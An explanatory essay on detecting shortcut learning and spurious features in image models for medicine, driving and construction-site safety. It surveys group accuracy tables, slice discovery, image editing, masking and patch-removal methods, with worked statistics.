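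Preparing images can also introduce a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (2025) examined a routine step in which software removes the skull from a brain scan. The step improved accuracy, but the study concludes that it did so by steering the network towards brain volume. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so volume is a legitimate sign. The objection is that the features the network used depended on a processing step rather than on the tissue in the scan.

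### Alarms on building sites

Being struck by a vehicle or machine is one of the main causes of death in construction, and an excavator's swinging arm is a typical danger. Some developers want to use vision-language models to monitor site cameras and warn when a worker comes too close. The danger requires both a worker and an excavator, but the core feature is their relative position. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested in November whether two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, respond to that position or only to the presence of both.

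Zhou took photographs of real sites, erased every worker with editing software, and made two versions of each photograph by pasting one worker near the excavator or far from it, at about the same height in the picture. After manual checks, 355 pairs remained. Zhou then asked the models a question that described the danger zone and allowed only the answers "HAZARD" and "SAFE". The table also gives each model's average score, which is positive when the model favours "HAZARD".

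| Scene | Qwen: alarms | Qwen: score | InternVL: alarms | InternVL: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 76% | 0.69 | 100% | 8.03 |
| Worker near | 85% | 1.31 | 100% | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, which moved the average from "SAFE" to "HAZARD". Moving the same worker into danger added only another 0.62. Qwen still flagged a hazard in 66% of the scenes in the most distant quarter, where the worker stood at least three and a half machine lengths away. For InternVL, an excavator and a question about danger were enough to trigger a hazard warning, even with no worker in the picture.

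The edited pairs are good evidence of reliance because little else in the picture changed. But part of the effect may come from the editing. Only the scenes with a worker contained a pasted cutout, and its edges or artificial shadow could have influenced the answer. When asked directly, Qwen reported seeing a worker in just 55% of the distant scenes.

Zhou also tested Qwen on 50 unedited photographs of each kind. Qwen raised the alarm for 34% of those with only an excavator (23% after excluding some doubtful images), 48% of those with a distant worker and 98% of those with a worker close by. The worker's position seems to matter more than the worker's presence in these photographs, the reverse of the result on edited pairs. However, the photographs showed different sites, so other differences may have contributed.

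In a harder test, Zhou took 70 photographs in which human annotators had marked a worker inside the excavator's operating radius and 70 in which a worker and an excavator were both present but nobody had broken the rule. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations, a sensitivity of 93%, but correctly labeled only 8 of the 70 safe scenes as safe, a specificity of 11%. Suppose a site camera records 1,000 scenes with a worker and an excavator, and 20 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the model would catch about 19 of the 20 but raise about 870 false alarms, so only one alarm in 47 would be real. Workers soon ignore or switch off such a system. A test set in which most safe photographs lack a worker or a machine would not reveal this problem, because a model could score well by checking only whether both are present.

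Zhou argues that the models encode where the worker stands but give it too little weight. On the edited pairs, a simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity distinguished near from distant workers with an AUC of 0.82, against 0.68 for Qwen's own answers. On the unedited photographs the same classifier scored only 0.52, so there the models may not encode the position in a usable form. Removing individual neurons or groups of attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the input) did not fix the false alarms. Lowering Qwen's score only when the classifier indicated a distant worker raised specificity on the edited pairs from 36% to 58% at the same sensitivity, but no version of this method changed any of InternVL's answers.

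### Driving

Road scenes contain many contextual cues that usually correlate with the right answer, such as crossings near pedestrians and brake lights on stopped cars. A distant pedestrian also fills very little of a camera's frame, and Fatima and colleagues found, using everyday photographs, that the background matters most when the object is small.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated a shortcut in networks trained to imitate recorded driving in a simulator. In the recordings, a stationary car usually stayed still a moment later because it was waiting at a light or in traffic. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some of the simulated cars stopped and did not start moving again. The networks received speed separately from the camera images, so an auditor who altered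 only the images could miss this dependence.

Evidence from public roads is harder to interpret. In 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was investigating how Tesla's driver assistance performs in poor visibility and how openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, behaves around stopped vehicles. The agency opened the Tesla inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust.

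Spurious features could contribute to crashes with pedestrians in fog and with stopped cars. A model might recognise pedestrians partly by the crossing or pavement around them, which fog hides, or recognise vehicles in its lane partly by their movement, which a stopped car lacks. But poor visibility alone could also explain a missed pedestrian, and a crash with a stopped car may happen because the system detected the car but braked too late, or because the driver failed to take over.

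Crash files seldom establish which feature of the scene the model used, although they can record speeds, braking, weather, the driver's actions and sometimes video. To find out, investigators would need the exact software version and the original sensor data. They would then have to rerun the model with one thing changed, for example with a stopped car's hazard lights turned off.

### No rate for deployed systems

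Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to a November 2024 review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. They went through 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. Those 37 are about detecting or reducing shortcuts, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary studies test for them. "Most" is better read as the reviewers' judgement of the field than as a measured proportion.

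The 2026 review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* counted how many studies used a weaker safeguard, testing on independent data. Only nine studies (27%) did, and eight of them used the same second dataset. Five others claimed an external test but had only held back images from one clinic in the project that supplied their training images, taken with the same imaging protocol. Models tested externally had lower AUCs than those that were not.

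A team that checks for shortcuts may still miss them. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. This gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays. The performance figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of them, but the study warns that shortcuts there can be harder to see. Some developers now try to anticipate shortcuts. A 2025 protocol for software that grades prostate biopsies, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, identifies the scanner as a likely source, because the severity of patients' cancers varies between clinics.

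Little of this concerns products in use. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* exposed faulty models during the pandemic. Imaging Technology News then reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but could not determine whether they had used it on patients or only for research. Alex DeGrave, one of the study's researchers, thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, but said complete information about where and how such models had been deployed was unavailable.

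No survey gives the share of deployed medical, driving or site-safety systems that rely on a spurious feature. The share can't be estimated by averaging the published cases, because researchers mostly chose models and features where they expected to find a problem, and in SpurBreast they created the problem themselves. Estimating it would require a representative sample of systems in use, access to each system, and conflict images for each task.

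## Listing suspects and testing accuracy group by group

An audit can start before anyone looks inside the model. The auditor lists suspects, or features that might be spurious, and checks which of them predict the label in the data. The auditor then compares the model's accuracy on images with and without each suspect.

### Drawing up the list

The best guide to suspects is the history of the image: who asked for it, where and with what equipment it was taken, and what had already happened to the patient or the scene. Traces of what people did because they already suspected the diagnosis, such as the chest drain, deserve particular attention. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes another example in its survey of known failures. Dermatologists mark worrying lesions with surgical ink, and melanoma detectors have learned to rely on the ink, so they do worse on unmarked cancers.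 A suspect can also be associated with the absence of disease. In one collection of skin images, colour charts appeared more often beside benign lesions, and a model trained on those images did poorly on malignant lesions with a chart.

| Kind of suspect | Examples | How to label it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | scanner make, field strength, portable or fixed machine | data stored with the image |
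| Devices and markings | drains, heart-monitor cables, ink on skin | by hand, or with a second classifier |
| Text | side markers on X-rays, copyright tags | text-recognition software |
| Site | hospital, ward, camera position | data stored with the image |
| Weather and light | fog, glare, snow, night | time and weather records |
| Background | water behind a bird, pavement near a pedestrian | by hand, or with a second classifier |
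| Co-occurring objects | an excavator near a worker | object detector |
| Patient attributes | age, sex, earlier treatment | patient record |

Engineers shouldn't write this list alone. A radiographer knows that the sickest patients are imaged with the portable machine, but an engineer who has only the image files may not know this.

### Checking whether a suspect predicts the label

For one yes-or-no suspect, counting is enough. In the archive of 1,000 chest X-rays, the drain alone gives an AUC of 0.98.

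When there are dozens of recorded facts, the auditor can train a small classifier on the metadata alone and measure its AUC on patients it has not seen. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the auditor retrains with one fact at a time to find which are responsible. Small test sets produce false leads. With 100 positive and 100 negative images, a classifier that guesses at random would have an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests.

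The result also gives a baseline for judging the image model's score, as the hospital-only prediction did for the pneumonia network. But some facts, such as age, can be legitimate predictors.

A border-only test can reveal some cues that nobody recorded in the metadata. The auditor blacks out the part of every image that contains the core feature, such as the whole chest, and trains a new network on what is left. If that network can still predict a collapsed lung, something at the edge of the image is correlated with the label, perhaps a text marker or the way the technician positioned the patient. The blacked-out area must have the same shape in every image. If an auditor of a driving system blacks out only the pedestrians, the network can learn to predict pedestrians from the blacked-out areas themselves.

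A border-only test would miss most of a chest drain, because the drain lies across the chest. A poor score therefore rules out spurious features only in the border. Neither test involves the model under audit, so neither can show that the model relies on a spurious feature.

### Building the group table

The next step is to run the model on images that nobody used to train or choose it, and to count the correct answers in every group. Suppose a model that relies partly on drains gives these results on a fresh sample of 1,000 X-rays:

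| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, drain visible | 490 | 480 | 98% | 96–99% |
| Collapse, no drain | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31–83% |
| No collapse, drain visible | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40–89% |
| No collapse, no drain | 490 | 483 | 99% | 97–99% |

Average accuracy is 97.6% and worst-group accuracy is 60%. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

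( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images in the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ten images, the model's true accuracy on undrained collapses could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Ten images are enough to raise an alarm, since even 83% is far below 98%, but too few to tell how bad the problem is.

Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to come out too low when there are many small groups. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 16 groups, and each group has ten test images. In about 69% of such tests, at least one group will score 70% or less. The auditor should test the worst group again on new images before drawing conclusions about it.

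Errors in the group labels have the opposite effect and can hide a serious failure. If 5% of the drain labels in the archive are wrong, about 25 of the 490 drained collapses end up in the "no drain" row, with the nine or ten images that belong there. A classifier that responds only to drains would then score about 72% in that row instead of 0%. A radiologist should correct the row, which requires checking only about 35 images.

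Many collections have no drain labels. To get them for CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, Kina and Petersen trained a drain classifier on a labelled subset. It reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, but with so few images the true value could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.94. They kept only the images with very high or very low predicted drain probabilities, using cut-offs that would retain about a fifth of their validation images. This reduces wrong labels, but it probably also removes faint and partly hidden drains, so the table describes only the clear cases. They also used one image per patient, choosing a conflict image where possible.

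### How many conflict images are enough

By the rule of three, if a model detects every collapsed lung in about 3,000 images of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. The same claim takes about 4,700 images if the model misses one case and about 6,300 if it misses two.

Even a good model can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 images without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, a developer must build a model with an error rate far below the limit or collect many more images.

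An auditor drawing X-rays at random would need about 300,000 to find 3,000 collapsed lungs without a drain. It takes much less work to search the first X-rays of patients who later received a drain, and the X-rays of patients whose small collapse doctors watched without treating. The auditor must choose images by their label and the suspected feature, never by whether the model got them wrong, because selecting on errors would distort the measured error rate.

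Each added suspect doubles the number of groups. With two labels and k yes-or-no suspects there are 2^(k+1) groups, which is 4 for one suspect, 64 for five and 2,048 for ten. At 3,000 images per group, ten suspects would require over six million images, and some combinations may not exist anywhere. A practical compromise is a separate four-row table for each suspect, which gives 40 overlapping groups for ten suspects and allows the same images to be used in every table. This misses failures that occur only when two features appear together, such as a drain in an image from a portable machine. Checking every pair of ten suspects gives 360 groups, so I would check only the pairs that a domain expert considers plausible.

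### Testing at another site

Testing on images from a new hospital or city is useful for suspects that change with the location, such as scanners and text markers, but may work poorly for chest drains. Suppose a second hospital has drains in 90% of its images of collapsed lungs and 5% of the others. A classifier that responds only to drains would score an AUC of 0.925 there, compared with 0.98 at the original hospital, and most teams would call that a success. In an emergency department that takes most X-rays before treatment, the figures might be 20% and 2%, and the AUC would drop to 0.59. The auditor should therefore first measure how strongly drains correlate with collapsed lungs at the new site, and choose a site where the correlation is weak over one that is just far away.

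A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the new hospital may have harder cases or define the disease differently. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that testing on shifted data can expose gaps between groups without showing which part of the image is responsible. Comparing accuracy group by group at both sites helps. If accuracy falls only for collapsed lungs without a drain, the drain is a much stronger suspect than if accuracy falls for every group.

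### Groups that nobody has labelled

Slice discovery is a way to look for groups missing from the list. A slice is a set of images that share some property, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, has three steps.

Domino uses a second network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. For everyday photographs, this network is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts and embeds both images and phrases so that they can be compared directly. For chest X-rays, the researchers trained similar networks on images and radiologists' reports.

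**Cluster.** Domino then sorts the images into 25 clusters by their embedding z, their true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. It looks for the clusters that make this sum over all images i as large as possible:

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

S_j stands for membership of cluster j, and γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. The researchers used γ = 10, which gives labels and predictions a lot of weight. Suppose the model calls 90% of the images in one cluster healthy and 10% of those in another. For an image that the model calls healthy, the prediction favours the first cluster by a factor of 9 when γ is 1, and by about 3.5 billion when γ is 10. Collapsed lungs that the model misses therefore end up in different clusters from those it detects, even if the X-rays look alike. Domino returns the clusters in which labels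 and predictions differ most.

To describe each of these clusters, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best fits the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of collapsed lungs would often be "collapsed lung".

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that clusters of embeddings may miss failures caused by irregularities in the image signal, because networks learn to ignore those irregularities. They instead clustered X-rays by how the signal divides between coarse and fine detail, which depends on things like sharpness and sensor noise. The AUC of disease classifiers varied up to nearly twice as much across these clusters as across random clusters with the same sizes and label mix.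 Those images came from four collections, so the clusters may partly reflect which collection each image came from, but accuracy also differed between clusters within single collections. An auditor could add sharpness and noise to the list of suspects, although classifiers may do worse on blurred X-rays simply because they are harder to read.

*Slicing Through Bias*, a 2024 study of chest X-rays, used slice discovery to rediscover classifiers' known reliance on chest drains. It also suggested a new suspect, ECG cables, for classifiers that detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. Its results further suggest that drains explain a gap in accuracy between men and women that others had attributed to biology, since the two sexes had drains at different rates.

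### How often slice discovery succeeds

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew of a slice where the model did badly. Domino accurately identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This isn't a detection rate for spurious features, because the slice came from a correlation between the label and another feature in only 706 of the cases. In the others, the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. Thirty of the cases used recordings of brain activity instead of images.

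On the correlation slices, simply sorting the images by true label and prediction often did better than Domino's much more complex clustering. In the archive, for example, the only collapsed lungs that the drain-only classifier labels healthy are the ten without drains, so sorting puts those ten in their own group. An auditor should look through the misses and the false alarms separately before trying anything more elaborate.

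Later studies mostly report precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that links each image to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set with large errors and many links inside it. On correlation slices from Domino's benchmark, the method reached 47.4%, compared with 36.2% for Domino. Even with the better method, fewer than five of the ten images on average belonged to the slice the auditor was supposed to recognise.

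*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Its method requires a network that first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. On the photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, it reached a precision-at-10 of 83%, compared with 53% for Domino on an ordinary network. Only 5% of all the images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the known groups, so its result was weaker than the 53% suggests.

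Konforti and colleagues gave their network labels for the background, which was the spurious feature. An auditor with those labels can make a group table directly, so their method was more useful for finding a combination of features that the table would miss. The network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, and one slice of its errors was land birds that it had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were water birds, so the mistaken size and the water together led the network to misclassify these land birds.

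For driving, the model usually has to locate objects as well as name them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model then scored how well each object fitted each condition, and the researchers kept the conditions for which errors rose with the score. They tested the method on street scenes, everyday photographs and faces, using slices defined by three experts. Precision-at-10 for object detection was 73%, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had replaced the models' predictions with the right answers everywhere outside the defined slices, which left no other errors to complicate the search.

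Models usually have several weaknesses at once, which makes the search harder. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted one to three blind spots in each model by mislabeling some kinds of training images. They then measured what share of the blind spots each method found.

| Method | Simple artificial images | Real photographs |
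|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The rates on real photographs are lower even though the researchers relaxed the criteria for success there. All the methods did worse as the number of blind spots grew, often because they merged two into one. Wrong labels aren't the same as a spurious correlation, so these percentages may not carry over to drains. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about results from tests with a single planted problem.

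### From a cluster of images to a tested suspect

Someone also has to work out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe the group on which an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's and 35% of those based on a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

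Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as descriptions in general. Plumb and colleagues explain how a description can fit the photographs and still be wrong. If a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people, a method that collects errors may return only the other 10%, and the user will conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. The three students who viewed each slice all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

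A slice is therefore only a new suspect. To test it, the auditor has to describe it in words, label new images for it, including those the model gets right, and add it to the group table. The number of slices is also a poor guide to the number of faults. *HiBug2* (2025) describes an experiment in which repairing one slice also improved accuracy on overlapping slices.

### Features that never conflict with the label

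Group tables and slice discovery both depend on conflict images. Suppose every collapsed lung in the test data had a drain and no other lung did. A classifier that responded only to drains would make no mistakes, so slice discovery would have no errors to cluster. If drains were on the list of suspects, two rows of the group table would be empty, and the auditor would know that nobody had tested the model on collapsed lungs without drains. If drains were not on the list, nothing in this step would draw attention to them.

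The bird feeder in ImageNet was a feature of this kind, and Neuhaus and colleagues had to look outside the dataset for photographs that exposed it.

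## Changing one feature of the image and watching the output

A group table compares different images, so a gap between drained and undrained collapses may come from the drains or from the size of the collapses. An auditor can separate the two by changing one feature of an image and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. The patient, the scanner and the lung stay the same, so if the edit changed only the drain, the drain caused any difference in the outputs, but it is hard to change the drain without changing anything else in the image.

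### Pasting a drain into 400 X-rays

The simplest edit is to cut a drain out of one X-ray and paste it into another. Suppose an auditor collects X-rays from 400 patients who have neither a collapsed lung nor a drain, and the model labels them all normal. After the auditor pastes a drain into each X-ray, the model labels 120 of them as showing a collapsed lung. The auditor then pastes a control patch into the same places in the original X-rays. The patch is a strip as long, wide and bright as the drain but without its tubular structure, and with it the model labels 12 X-rays as showing a collapsed lung.

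- Drain: 120 / 400 = 30%
- Control patch: 12 / 400 = 3%
- Paired difference: 30% − 3% = 27 percentage points

The 30% is the spurious score. The 3% estimates how often the editing itself changes the model's output, for example because the strip leaves a visible seam or hides part of the lung.

Both edits used the same 400 X-rays, so the uncertainty depends on how many images flipped under only one of them. If b images flipped only with the drain and c only with the control patch, the standard error of the difference is

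√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Here b − c is 108 however much the two sets of flips overlap. If all 12 control flips were among the 120 drain flips, b is 108, c is 0, and the 95% interval is 22.6 to 31.4 points. If none were, b is 120, c is 12, and the interval is 22.0 to 32.0 points.

The auditor can conclude that the model relies on drains and that adding one causes a false alarm in roughly a quarter of these normal X-rays, beyond any caused by editing itself. This doesn't mean the model misses a quarter of collapsed lungs without drains. To measure that, the auditor needs to erase drains from X-rays of collapsed lungs and, as a control, erase an equally long strip elsewhere. The auditor should also record the model's probabilities to catch shifts too small to change its classification.

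The interval accounts for variation among X-rays but not among drains. If the auditor pasted the same drain 400 times, the experiment tested only one drain. Likewise, if no output had flipped, the rule of three would put the flip rate below 0.75%, but only for drains like the ones pasted.

Zhou's excavator test had no control of this kind for the scenes without a worker. Pasting a traffic cone into those scenes at the same size would have shown how much of the jump in alarms came from the pasting itself.

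### Erasing objects from driving scenes

Some driving models write a sentence about the scene before they plan the car's path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. They marked the object in every camera view and frame, and software filled in the road behind it. They erased 157 objects for the model Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

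An erased car can leave its shadow on the road or the red glare of its tail lights, and a model may react to either. The researchers therefore compared three removal programs and chose one that also removes such effects. Five people rated the quality of its edits 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. The researchers discarded any scene in which a leftover trace identified the object.

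After the edit, the models' explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but their paths did not always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would move right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, the explanation changed to moving left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed almost the same. Even in unedited scenes, the model's path ended on the side given in its explanation in only 71 of 155 cases. An auditor of such a system should measure the path and not rely on the explanation.

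The size of a change in the path also needs to be judged against a reference. Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras completely, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 3.28 metres. Rewriting the decision in the model's explanation moved the path by 0.64 metres more than harmless rewording did, or 19% of the effect of blanking. The effect of erasing a crossing or brake light can also be expressed as a percentage of the effect of blanking.

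The direction in which the output changes also matters. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a drop in a driving score doesn't show whether the system became more or less cautious. Its tests change either a cause, such as a pedestrian, or a nuisance, such as the lighting, and record the direction in which the plan changes. Adding a pedestrian to the car's path should make the plan more cautious, and a modest change in lighting should leave it unchanged.

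A driving system also receives inputs other than the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that uses a front camera, the car's past motion and the intended route. They combined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's final internal activity, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Route and motion accounted for the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on the routes and histories the researchers chose, but they show why an image edit might barely affect such a planner. The auditor should also keep the image fixed and change the recorded speed, which could expose a shortcut like the one that left Codevilla and colleagues' simulated cars standing still.

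Gagvani and colleagues edited images while holding motion and route fixed. A vision-language model wrote edit instructions to suit each scene, for example adding pedestrians only where a crossing was visible. This makes the edits realistic but preserves the correlation between pedestrians and crossings. To test whether a planner uses the crossing to recognise pedestrians, the auditor needs images of pedestrians where there is no crossing.

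Editing software can also make unrequested changes, such as altering a lane marking next to the new pedestrian. In *SparseWAM* (2026), two people checked every edited frame to make sure that the intended change was complete, that the road, the viewpoint and the other road users were unchanged, and that the picture had no visible flaws. If a scene is recorded by several cameras, the edit must also be consistent across them. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which adds hazards to real scenes, uses a vision-language model to check this. Neither inspection will catch editing traces that are too faint to see, so the auditor still needs a control edit.

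### Swapping the background and masking the core feature

An auditor can test whether a model relies on the background by cutting out the object and pasting it into a different scene, as Fatima and colleagues did. Using two new backgrounds for each object, one typical and one unusual, separates the effect of the background from that of the pasting. Both edited images have seams, but only the unusual background conflicts with the label. If a model recognises 90% of cows in the original photographs, 80% on other meadows and 60% on beaches, then about ten points of the drop come from the editing and twenty from the beach.

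In masking, the auditor instead covers the core feature and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. *Mask of Truth*, which first appeared in December 2024, applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. The researchers made four altered versions of each image. Two had the lungs blacked out, one along their outline and one with a rectangle. The other two kept only the lungs or only the rectangle. They trained networks on each version and on the full images, then tested every network on all five versions.

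The network trained on full images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out along their outline, but 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. The fluid collects outside the lung, between it and the chest wall, so cutting along the lung's outline may have left the core feature in the first set of images and removed it from the second. This could explain the gap even if the network didn't use a shortcut. Showing the whole rectangle around the lungs raised the AUC to 0.91, which fits this explanation.

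The rectangles give better evidence of cues elsewhere in the image. Networks trained and tested with the entire rectangle blacked out still scored at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one was an enlarged heart that the mask left visible. The networks were evidently using something that doctors don't use. But as with the border-only test, the network trained on full images may not use these cues.

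The study also tested glaucoma detection on 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks that never saw the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, and a network that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78. Although these scores suggest that the networks use the disc, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the network had apparently learned to respond to the size of the hole in the mask.

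As in the border-only test, the mask should be the same on every image, because even a rectangle fitted to each patient's lungs reveals their size. The auditor should also cover an equal area elsewhere as a control, since a model can fail just because a large black shape is unlike anything in its training data.

### Removing one patch at a time

With a vision transformer, an auditor can remove part of an image without painting over it. The network cuts the image into small squares and processes them as a list, so the auditor can leave squares out. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) show why this helps. When they blacked out parts of some photographs, the older network ResNet-50 labelled a panda "soccer ball" and a tennis ball "mousetrap". Transformers that skipped the same parts still gave the right answers in these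 examples.

In their experiment each image consisted of 196 patches. The researchers removed one patch k at a time and recorded how far the model's probability for the correct class fell:

Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋k

Here ŷ is the probability with all the patches and ŷ₋k the probability without patch k. They then divided the largest drop outside the object's hand-drawn bounding box by the largest drop inside it. Suppose the model gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.90. If removing one patch of the bird lowers it to 0.80 and removing one patch of the feeder lowers it to 0.70, the index is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. An index above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object's box.

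Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation photographs, leaving out 11,221 in which the box filled nearly the whole picture. They compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, learned mainly from unlabelled images.

| Average index | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,317 images that all three classified correctly | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
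| 12,458 images that at least one misclassified | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correct images, object covers 1–40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Correct images, object covers 121–160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

So the training method made a difference even with the same architecture. Classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "puck", where the object is tiny and the players are large, had the highest averages. In some photographs the influential patch contained a watermark, which nobody had listed as a possible spurious feature beforehand. The researchers also fine-tuned three transformers to classify breast masses on mammograms, and found that in some images the influential patches showed chest fat outside the breast.

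A bias in the index could explain part of the effect of size. A small object leaves more than 150 patches outside its box and at most 40 inside, and the largest of 150 noisy numbers tends to exceed the largest of 40. The box also only approximates the core feature. A drain that crosses a collapsed lung lies inside any box around that lung, so the index would count it as core. Kang and colleagues did not check the index against known spurious features.

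Removing single patches can also miss a large feature. If a drain crosses eight patches, removing any one of them leaves about seven eighths of the drain visible, and the output may hardly change. In the ImageNet photographs, removing the most influential patch lowered the model's confidence by only 3 to 6 percentage points on average. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on a drain should remove all of the drain's patches together and compare the result with that of removing an equally long row of patches elsewhere.

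### Editing with a generator

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. By doing this repeatedly, it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture or redraw part of an existing one. To make a specific edit, the auditor describes the change in words, such as "add a chest drain". *Mask of Truth* describes an editor of this kind for medical images, by Pérez-García and colleagues. Its user also marks which area to change and which to preserve. The new drain then blends in with the ribs and shadows around it, and most of the image stays the same.

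Generators learn from data too, and can pick up the same correlation as the classifier. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from a method called ACE. When ACE made faces look older, it put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age go together among the men in its data. A generator trained on the X-ray archive might add a slight lung collapse whenever it adds a drain. The classifier's output would then correctly change because of the collapse, but the auditor would wrongly attribute the change to the drain.

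To check that the edit hasn't changed the lung's diagnosis, radiologists can assess the original and edited images without knowing which is which, and any pair in which their assessment of the lung changes is rejected. Another classifier trained on the same archive can't replace them, because it may have learned to infer the collapse from the drain. Marking the lung as an area to preserve also helps, though editing a drain that crosses the lung has to change some of that area.

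### Searching for the smallest realistic change

A diffusion model can also search for an edit that nobody has named. Let f(x) be positive when the classifier assigns an image x to its current class and negative when it does not. The search looks for an altered image x̃ that solves

minimise d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here d measures how different the two images are, and M is the set of realistic images, which the diffusion model approximates. The goal is to find the smallest realistic change that flips the output.

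Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, carry out the search in these steps:

1. Train a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly as the image changes.
2. Add noise to the image, let the diffusion model clean it up, and work out which small changes would lower the copy's score.
3. Make those changes, but restore the original pixels where little has changed.
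4. Repeat until the original classifier's output flips.
5. Start again from the original image, this time blocking the changes already found, so that the next result has to use a different feature.

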